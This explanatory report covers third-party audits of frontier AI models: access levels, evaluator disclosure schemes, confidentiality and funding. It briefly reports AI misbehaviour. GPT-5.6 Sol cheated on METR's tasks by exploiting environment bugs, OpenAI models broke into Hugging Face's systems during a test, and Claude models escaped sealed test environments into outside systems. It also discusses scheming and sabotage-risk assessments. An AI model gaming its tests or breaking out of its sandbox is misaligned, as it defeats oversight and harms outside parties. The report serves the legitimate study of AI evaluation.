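# Transparency of AI Evaluators and the Tools and Access That Outside Audits Need

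## What an outside audit of an AI system is

An outside audit of an AI system is a check by an organisation that did not build the system. The auditor starts from a stated standard or question, gathers evidence about the system or the company that built it, and reaches a reasoned conclusion. Aircraft makers, food producers and listed companies have undergone such checks for decades. The first attempts to audit the most advanced AI models date from 2023, and these audits happen mostly because developers (the companies that train AI models and control access to them) agree to them.

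*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside audits on the grounds that self-assessment has two weaknesses. A developer can miss things about its own system, and a developer with a launch date has a reason to stop looking. The paper also argues that publishing more information would help only so far, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

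### Evaluation, audit and third-party evaluator

An evaluation is a test or study that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as skill at hacking or biology, while others look for bad tendencies, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned.

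An audit assesses whether evaluation results support what a developer has said about its AI system. The results alone don't settle whether the system is safe enough. For example, an evaluation might show that a model completes half of a set of day-long programming tasks. If the developer has stated that the model cannot run a research project unaided, an auditor has to work out whether the result supports that statement, contradicts it or has little bearing on it.

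The field uses these terms more loosely. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general term and "verification" for confirming one specific claim. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and in January 2026 they judged that auditing in this sense did not yet exist. The definition here is wider and includes audits with limited access, so it is especially important to know how much access the auditors had.

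A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests or audits the developer's systems. The developer does not employ the testers, but it may still choose the questions they answer. Developers run most tests themselves, since they know the system best and have the strongest interest in the result. They also hire specialists to help, such as a biosecurity expert who designs a test for the developer's internal use. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, calls this "supplementation". The expert's work may be excellent, but the developer sets the question and the terms. An independent evaluator chooses its own questions and methods and reports what it finds without undue influence from the developer or a funder.

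Developers' definitions tend not to distinguish between hired specialists and independent outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, which could describe the work of either. The Forum has a separate category for tests whose methods the assessor chooses, but it would also let a sufficiently independent team of the developer's own staff run them.

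The amount of work involved in "external testing" varies just as much. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked developers' safety practices, gave rough estimates for two kinds. In external red-teaming, several subject experts each spend about ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour in whatever way occurs to them. In an external model evaluation, a specialist team runs standardised tests that took it roughly 10,000 hours to develop. A company that has done only external red-teaming can still truthfully report that outsiders tested its model.

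### What there is to audit

The narrowest thing an outside audit can examine is a model. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a suite of software tasks to gauge what it could do. An audit can also examine a deployed product, which is the model plus everything around it, including instructions, filters, tools and account checks. Firms such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan test whether such safeguards hold up against people who try to defeat them.

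Auditing a company's practices is different because the evidence is in records and in what staff say. Leading developers already commission conventional security audits, for example under SOC 2, a standard for how a firm protects data. Their handling of AI-specific risk has had much less scrutiny, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies from the outside, with Anthropic placed first and three companies failing. Such exercises draw mainly on public information, so they can't replace an audit.

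Finally, an auditor can check a written safety claim. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report's section on catastrophic risk from models automating research and development.

Confusing these objects makes it easy to draw a false conclusion from a sound audit. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while the developer runs a riskier system elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it is their main reason for wanting audits of whole companies.

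### Black box, grey box, white box

What an auditor can conclude also depends on what the developer lets it see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. This is roughly the access a paying customer gets, though an auditor may get it before release. If the model does something dangerous, the auditor knows the model is capable of that behaviour, but if it doesn't, the auditor knows only that the inputs it tried didn't bring the behaviour out.

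White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it processes an input. Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access. An evaluator might see the probabilities behind an output, and so learn whether the model was very unlikely to give a harmful answer or nearly gave it. Brundage and colleagues also count as grey-box access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

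Plenty of what an auditor needs is in no box at all. The same authors use "outside-the-box" for training data, source code, internal documents and special versions of a model, such as one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Real engagements mix the categories. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the final model, a "railfree" variant, the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and written answers to a questionnaire. That was generous by the standards of the field: at the turn of 2026 most evaluators had black-box access only. (How much access a given conclusion requires, and the graded scales that people have proposed for it, come up in a later section.)

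### The main evaluators

A handful of names recur throughout the subject.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them.
- Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, that is, covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, measures what models can do in biology.
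- Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.
- Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models, including while they are still in training.
- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and the developers fixed some of the problems they found.

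The field is tiny compared with the industry it examines. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues estimate that it has a few hundred specialist staff.

One organisation can also have different roles in different engagements, so a reader can't tell from the evaluator's name alone which kind of work a report describes. Under an agreement with OpenAI, for example, Goodfire analyses the company's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. The work is therefore partly supplementation and partly independent research.

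### From informal pilots to public demand

METR began in 2022, when Beth Barnes left OpenAI, partly because she believed a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that METR was first called ARC Evals and was part of another nonprofit until it became independent in December 2023. In the first half of 2023, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and many people took this to mean that the leading developers now had an auditor.

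METR itself said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It gave three reasons. First, the work fell under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Second, there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect the decision to release. Third, METR's access was too poor for a proper evaluation. OpenAI had provided several early versions of GPT-4 but not the version it released, and had not allowed METR to fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks).

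In 2024 AI Lab Watch complained that METR appeared to have had no special access since those two tests, and that other evaluators had little either. The blog could find only one recent case in public information of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had given the UK institute a version with its safety training in place and no option to fine-tune it. The blog argued that this was a weak test because an evaluator should have somewhat deeper access than users will, so that its failure to find a danger is better evidence of what users will be able to do.

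Developers had some reasons to limit access to their models. Sharing an unreleased model risks leaks about products and capabilities, and Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support. AI Lab Watch granted that deep access might be hard to engineer but did not see how ordinary query access would be.

The strong form of this complaint was soon out of date. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and reported giving assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. By 2026 the debate had moved from whether outsiders got access to how much they could do with it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers said they sometimes had days with a model when they used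 to have weeks.

Two incidents followed in summer 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had entered outside organisations' systems. METR documented the first case with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and took on the investigation of the second, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

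Both incidents happened during the developers' own testing, so an outside check of the finished product in the weeks before launch would have come too late to prevent either one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had this in mind when he wrote, as Axios reported, that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Demand therefore shifted towards audits of how companies train and handle their models. In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document that included a pledge to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic also made plans to let some evaluators work inside the company. Because the pledge allows either an auditor or an evaluator, a company could try to meet it with a full audit against a stated standard or with a round of tests with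 no particular question to answer.

### A review without new tests

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is hard to classify under these definitions. Anthropic's report argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR checked the argument but ran no new tests of the models.

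Over about two months, METR saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from Anthropic's earlier tests. It sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm or explain. It then got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether the accounts matched. METR agreed that the risk was low but recorded three significant and nine minor issues with the report's reasoning.

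There are decent reasons not to call this an audit. Anthropic framed the question and supplied nearly all the evidence. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model, and it had managed to interview only one employee by the time of publication. It acknowledged that it had taken many answers on good faith and that the process would not withstand a developer determined to game it. The Frontier Model Forum, which calls this type of exercise a holistic review, concedes a related weakness, which is that a system may not work as intended in the documents that describe it.

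Anthropic first said that its training put only negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider with only the published text could not have prompted this revision.

Brundage and colleagues place the review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. This classification calls for some caution, because three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, and because the paper's description of the lowest level includes query access to several versions of a model and private tests, neither of which was part of this review. Still, the classification seems right. METR checked a stated claim against evidence, some of it non-public, and published a reasoned conclusion, so the review was an audit. METR audited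 Anthropic's argument and did not independently test Claude, so its conclusion holds only as far as the facts that Anthropic supplied were true. In the 2023 pilots, by contrast, METR did test the models but, by its own account, did not conduct an audit.

METR ran no new tests for this review, but its earlier measurements of how long a software task the Claude models could complete informed its view of the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, relied more on outside evidence, using METR's own measurements, preliminary results from unreleased evaluations and other people's research. METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which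 is evidence no auditor can have before a release.

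## What evaluators should disclose about themselves and their work

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was useful to outsiders because METR explained how it had done the review and how much it had taken on trust. If METR had published only its agreement that the risk was low, readers could only have decided whether to trust it. Evaluator transparency means that an evaluator publishes its funding, its ties, the terms of its access, its methods and their limits, and any errors it later finds.

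An evaluator's transparency is separate from the developer's, which concerns what the company publishes about its models, mainly in a system card that describes a model and its safety tests. A company can publish a long system card with only one sentence about its outside testers. An evaluator can also describe its own tests in full when the developer has revealed almost nothing about the model.

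Transparency is also different from independence, because an evaluator can be entirely open about being dependent. METR opened its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of the post. The notice did not reduce OpenAI's control over the text, but it let readers know about that control and discount the report accordingly. Conversely, if an independent evaluator publishes only a score, readers cannot distinguish it from one that the developer paid for and approved.

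### What goes wrong when a disclosure is missing

If an evaluator reports that a model gives no useful help with a dangerous biology procedure but doesn't say who did the testing, a reader can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the testers lacked the skill to draw it out. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, therefore want evaluators to describe the expertise and background of the people involved, including their track record and standpoint. An organisation concerned about staff privacy can give this information in anonymous, aggregated form.

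Evaluators should disclose their funding and their ties to the developer so that readers can judge whether they had a reason to go easy on it. They should also disclose how the developer chose them. A developer could approach several firms and pick the one with the mildest tests. That firm's report might be honest, but only a disclosure about the selection would show readers why it was so favourable.

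Access matters most when a test finds nothing. A clean result is decent evidence after a month with an unprotected model, but weak evidence after three days with the public version. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe in *STREAM (ChemBio)* how leaving out details of access can mislead readers. If a company reports only tests run with safeguards on, the model looks less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak, an input that gets round the safeguards.

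An evaluation result can be meaningless without details about the method. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance for evaluators from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with different but similar questions, is 74% to 89%. A rival model that scores 87% looks better, but its range, calculated in a similar way, is about 79% to 92%, so the test offers little reason to prefer it.

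Test settings can matter as much as statistics. To evaluate its o3 model, OpenAI changed the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a public benchmark, into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test. But a reader who doesn't know about the change will compare the score with the wrong figures.

A redaction (the removal of information from a report before publication) may omit a minor detail, such as a product name, or the report's most important finding. SecureBio commits to indicating whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. This commitment is modest, but it gives readers the information they most need about a redaction.

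Finally, results become outdated, so Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to publish "obsolescence criteria", the changes that would make a finding no longer apply, such as substantial further training or a new use for the system. Evaluators also make mistakes, and someone reading a report a year later can't know whether it is still valid unless the evaluator publishes corrections where readers will see them.

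### The existing schemes

As NPR reported in September 2026, outside evaluators work without a uniform set of rules. They can choose from several voluntary schemes, which differ mainly in whether they cover the evaluator's relationship to the developer or the details of the test.

AEF-1 is mostly about the relationship between the evaluator and the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum issued it on 4 December 2025 as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as "a standard and checklist". METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) summarizes its subject as the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Under section 2.2, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly,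 including any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist restates such conditions as questions, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the word "simultaneously" by comparing the checklist with the rules of scientific journals, which normally cover competing interests from a set period in the past. PNAS, for example, counts those from the 48 months before submission. The AEF-1 question covers neither a job that ended last month nor an offer for next month, and Bak-Coleman reports a case of each kind. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic,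 the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

This criticism is fair, but Section 2.4 does contain a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which plainly covers a job negotiation with the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman's source for the Anthropic case is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks without being specifically asked. But checklists exist for evaluators who forget to disclose a conflict or would rather not mention it. A question about the past few years and about pending offers would close the gap with little effort.

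AEF-1 has had few users so far. In September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, cited early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three were involved in the standard or the Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve organisations as Forum members and objects to their close ties with industry and a small group of funders. Adoption by an evaluator that did not help write AEF-1 would be a better sign.

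SecureBio's published practices show what following AEF-1 involves day to day. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and reports which configurations it received. If it considers the access insufficient, it will say so in its public report. For each assessment, it discloses its funding or states that there was none, and it refuses any payment that depends on the results.

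Some of SecureBio's commitments go beyond the standard. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that its findings aren't taken out of context. It publishes errata when it finds a mistake or changes its mind, and it promises a time-stamped changelog for its practices. As far as its published practices show, nobody outside SecureBio checks whether it keeps these commitments, but they are specific and public enough that readers can notice if it breaks one.

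STREAM, by contrast, is almost entirely about the test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for the reports that developers publish with their models, after consulting 23 experts, and its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Its criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to, including which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability;
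- how the authors built and graded the test, down to the level of agreement between human graders;
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force and the techniques used to get its best performance;
- the scores, with measures of uncertainty and the number of runs;
- the human performance to which the authors compare the model;
- the interpretation, including what evidence would overturn the conclusion and any notable disagreement about it.

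STREAM has developers report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. This criterion is unusual and good because it gives readers a hint about whether the results could have changed anything. Its summary checklist doesn't cover who ran the evaluation, who paid for it or who approved the text. That makes sense for a company reporting on its own model, since its interests are obvious, but an outside evaluator could satisfy every criterion without disclosing its dependence on the developer.

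The Canadian guidance is much shorter and meant for every kind of evaluator. At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to state the purpose of the measurement and the contexts of use it applies to, outline the method, specify the model and its settings, explain the limits and statistical uncertainty, and disclose potential conflicts of interest. The guidance covers conflicts in one paragraph and doesn't list what counts as one. It is strongest on why evaluators should state a measurement's purpose. A test of what a typical user would see and a test of what a determined attacker could extract after hundreds of attempts are both legitimate, but a reader who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion from either. ISED also prefers flexible templates because it believes overly rigid ones may encourage gaming.

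Of these schemes, only audit cards were designed from the start to cover both the test and the circumstances around it. A card covers six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluate, how they do it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (including selection, pay and conflicts of interest), and review and communication. Throughout the card, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge their limitations. The card can be a section of an ordinary report. Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to specialist guidance for the details of a particular kind of test, so a biology evaluator could sensibly use an audit card for the circumstances and STREAM for the measurements.

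Both schemes measure only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM does not assess the quality of the evaluation itself, and an evaluator who openly explains why no review took place still gets full marks for review on an audit card. A high score therefore means that readers have the information they need to criticise the work, which may still be poor.

### What twenty reports left out

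Staufer and colleagues used their card to examine 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. They read each report and scored every principle and feature by hand, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for comprehensive information.

The reports did reasonably well at describing the test itself, averaging 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 for how they had done it, and 18 of the 20 included some discussion of limitations. They scored much lower on describing the evaluators and the circumstances of their work, averaging 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Twelve reports covered the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave any background. Seven specified the access or resources the evaluators had, and none gave obsolescence criteria.

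Only three reports, all from developers, included any information on how the organisation selected its evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts. Even that information tended to concern the people hired to provide a human comparison, not the core team of auditors. In the full table of scores, the seven reports by outside evaluators (three from METR, one from Apollo Research and three from government institutes) each scored zero on integrity. They gave readers no information about the evaluators' independence from the developer, although these organisations' value to the public depended on it.

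The three-point scale is crude, and the sample is small and was chosen by the researchers themselves. The reports also predate AEF-1, and evaluators now disclose more. Still, a result of zero out of seven doesn't depend much on where one draws the line between "minimal" and "comprehensive".

The study also offers some explanations, drawn from interviews with ten people who design evaluations, write reports or work on policy. One attributed the omissions to lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough to show an evaluation's quality. Several said that people in the field judge evaluators informally, by reputation. That may work among a few hundred specialists who know one another, but it doesn't help a legislator or a journalist. Official rules didn't push evaluators to do better either. Of 21 laws, norms and company policies the researchers checked, eight covered disclosure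 about the integrity of the process, and two covered disclosure of access and resources.

More reporting takes time, and Staufer and colleagues concede that the burden could fall hardest on small evaluators and rushed tests. This is a fair concern about methods, which can take a lot of work to document fully. It is less persuasive about integrity, because an evaluator can state in a few sentences who paid for the work, who chose the evaluator and who had to approve the text.

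### An audit card for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is short, and METR did not write it as an audit card. Here are its contents, sorted into the card's nine entries.

| Entry | What METR disclosed | What the report lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | METR tested capabilities rather than alignment because it sees capability as the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models | Little |
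| Assumptions | Where its own measurement fails, OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend are a fair guide | Any check of OpenAI's scores |
| Limitations | None of the estimates is robust, and the public should not treat the work as formal oversight | Little |
| Who | METR as an organisation | The testers' expertise and background |
| What | Software and research capabilities of the final model and a "railfree" version | Obsolescence criteria, plans to repeat the test |
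| How | The task suite, the agent software, a definition of cheating and three ways of scoring it | The number of runs |
| Access and resources | Two model versions, the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide, answers to a questionnaire | Length of access, staff time, computing budget |
| Integrity | The non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's approval of the post, OpenAI's legal power to block some conclusions | Payment, how OpenAI and METR came to work together |
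| Review and communication | A summary, an account of OpenAI's confidentiality review | Independent review, a route for corrections |

The entry on method is the report's best argument for evaluator transparency, because the result depends heavily on how METR counts cheating. METR uses its task suite to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts the suite.

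So a single scoring decision changes the result more than twentyfold. Any one of these figures could have been reported alone, and readers would have had no way to know that the others existed. METR published all three and declined to treat any of them as a robust measurement.

METR then had to rely instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. From these, it judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

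METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI, under which the company would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property but would not approve or reject conclusions about safety. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It could freely publish anything that rested only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If the benchmark scores were not yet public, that right covered METR's central conclusion.

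There's no sign that OpenAI used its power to block anything here, and METR considers it reasonable for developers to review reports for accidental leaks. But METR did not state whether it could have told readers if OpenAI had done so. Without an assurance that it could, readers of a favourable report can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

Even so, METR disclosed more about the integrity of the process than any of the seven outside reports in the study by Staufer and colleagues. It also rightly concluded that nobody should rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Its disclosures were weaker on the details that would have been easiest to provide, such as how many days METR had with the model and whether anyone paid for the work.

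### The case for keeping some things secret

One objection to openness is that it helps people misuse AI, and some parts of an evaluation are unsafe to publish. A test of whether a model can assist with a chemical weapon may consist of detailed questions about such weapons and the correct answers. As ISED points out, a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards gives step-by-step instructions to anyone who wants to do the same.

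The other objection is that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well because they were trained on the questions. This is called contamination. Some evaluators add canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help them detect whether a test has leaked into training data, but it's hard to keep anything public out of a training set. Developers could also use a published sample to generate thousands of similar practice questions. ISED therefore concludes that withholding a few questions won't help much, and that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of the test.

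Both objections are valid within limits. The usual reply is selective disclosure, in which the evaluator decides item by item what to release and to whom. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments, can get more sensitive material under controls. The developer may need everything, including the weaknesses the testers found, because it has to fix them. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, the evaluator can publicly explain how it built and validated the questions and include some harmless invented examples.

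SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and does not share solutions to its other private tasks with developers. It reports overall statistics so that companies can't train for particular tasks. It will also tell readers which of its tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. This reveals no test content, but it lets readers estimate how likely it is that a model was trained for the tests.

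A sceptic could object that selective disclosure lets people with a stake in the decision choose what to withhold. An evaluator might describe an embarrassing detail as dangerous, and a developer might do the same with a trade secret. One partial remedy in these schemes is to tie the decision to an outside criterion. SecureBio withholds biological information if it appears in an existing list of content that models should refuse to provide, or after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. It doesn't let developers redact unfavourable findings. The Forum's letter likewise lets developers redact only on a fixed set of grounds, including security, privacy and intellectual property, and requires a time limit.

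The other remedy is attestation. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers still can't see the details, but they know that someone with no commercial stake has looked at them.

The objections don't explain the omissions that Staufer and colleagues found. The reports covered methods fairly well, even though that is where disclosure is dangerous, but included almost nothing about money, selection and terms. Disclosing that a developer approved a press release, or how long an evaluator's contract lasted, would not help anyone build a weapon or give a model test material to train on. Commercial confidentiality may account for some of the omissions, for instance where the terms of access would reveal a launch date, but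 that reason no longer applies after the launch.

### Government institutes

Government institutes have the strongest case for disclosing little. They may test for abilities that bear directly on national security, and their staff may know things about weapons that they can't discuss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described the resulting tension between being open about methods and limiting the replication of dangerous capabilities. In its account of a discussion among government institutes, AISI writes that what evaluators should share "remains an open question", although the tension is likely to be weaker for harmless capabilities and public benchmarks.

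The institutes have made some progress on common rules. They belong to an international network set up in November 2024 by ten members, including Canada, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the US. AISI reported that the network completed its first best-practice guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES (2026) covers automated evaluations but not tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results, which are the areas where it is hardest to decide what to publish. The guidance would not cover METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, because that was a test of an agent.

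The scores from the audit-card study give a rough check on how far security can justify what the institutes leave out of their reports. One report on the UK institute's own evaluations averaged 0.67 and had nothing on the testers, their access or the integrity of the process. Later in 2024, the British and American institutes reported on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each of those reports averaged 1.25, the best result of any outside evaluator in the sample, and included at least some information on the testers and their access. The institutes were presumably no less concerned about security in November and December than earlier in the year, so security can't explain why the first report left this information out. None of the three reports had anything on the integrity of the process.

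In an extreme case, an institute might announce only that it tested a model before release and passed its findings to the developer. Selective disclosure justifies much of this silence. The institute should not publish its questions or the inputs that defeated the safeguards, and it has good reason to keep quiet about a weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed. The testing may still be useful, because the developer can fix problems and ministers can read the full results. But for everyone else, the announcement is evidence only that a test took place. It would be a mistake for a developer to cite it, or a reader to accept it, as a sign that the model is safe.

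The institute could improve on this without revealing anything secret. It could state which version it tested, what kind of access it had, how many days it had, and whether the developer had a say in the announcement. These facts matter even more if the institute is to vouch for other people's reports, as McCaslin and colleagues propose. Readers who can't see the sensitive details of a developer's test have to rely on the institute's word, so they need to know on what terms it deals with that developer.

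## Who pays evaluators and what they depend on

An evaluator needs money for staff and computing. It also needs things that only the developer can supply, such as an unreleased model and enough time to test it. The usual worry about independence is that whoever supplies these things can influence the findings. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The evaluator needs something from the developer.
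2. The developer can refuse to supply it next time.
3. An unwelcome finding makes a refusal more likely.
4. The evaluator knows this and goes easier on the developer, perhaps without noticing.

Even an evaluator that refuses developers' money needs something from them. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them for evaluations, research and engineering. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this access, along with its work on non-public models, gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

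Developers can also generally refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. A legal duty to undergo audits doesn't automatically change this. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance. Because the developer does the hiring, a particular auditor can still lose the job.

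There is much less evidence that developers refuse access to evaluators because of unwelcome findings. METR criticised the reasoning in two of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic then gave it more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times, so this shows little about how a developer would treat an evaluator that found the risk to be high. A developer also doesn't have to punish an evaluator openly, since it can invite a milder one next time. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot address the use of future access to influence current evaluations, and it's hard to see how a checklist for a single evaluation could.

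There is hardly any direct evidence on whether AI evaluators' incentives actually bias them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated an evaluator that becomes a company and is partly funded by fees from the developers it evaluates. In thirty runs with simple decision rules, market concentration rose slightly, but the change could easily have been due to chance. In two runs with language models making the decisions, concentration fell. Market concentration is also a poor measure of whether an evaluator has become lenient, so the simulation does not establish whether the fees lead to bias.

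Financial auditing provides better evidence on whether dependence biases findings. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list several threats to an assessor's independence, including reliance on contracts from one company, equity in it and the prospect of a job there. They report that empirical work on financial auditing has found that such incentives systematically push findings towards what management wants, but they cover this in one sentence and don't give the size of the effect. This evidence is a good reason to expect dependent evaluators to be somewhat lenient on average, but it can't show that any particular report is biased.

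### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or an average of just over two per system card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some developers fund evaluators that help assess them. The rest of the money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. This could partly be a coincidence in such a small field, so researchers compared the pattern with chance allocation and found that the actual funding was significantly more concentrated.

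These counts treat a quick benchmark run and a two-month review as one evaluation each, and they leave out outside tests that the developer doesn't cite. The study also notes that it can map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Evaluation reports have tended to omit who paid, so the true number of ties to developers is probably higher.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, lists every donation of at least $70,000 on its *Funders* page. The donations with a stated amount total roughly $50 million, of which about $48 million came from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving. Epoch deserves credit for publishing these figures, which exclude its income from contracts. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch would have to replace almost all of its large donations.

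*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary based on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. Large grants can arrive in one year and cover several, so the drop may look worse than it was, and Redwood was still investigating incidents in 2026. Even so, an organisation whose revenue varies this much has to be careful about offending donors.

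Bak-Coleman also warns that donors may have stakes in AI companies that AEF-1 doesn't require them to disclose. Such a stake could influence an evaluator less directly than a fee from the developer, because the donor would have to care about a particular finding and the evaluator would have to know that. Still, when a few donors support most of the field, one donor's investments could affect many evaluators.

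### Donations, fees, investors and taxes

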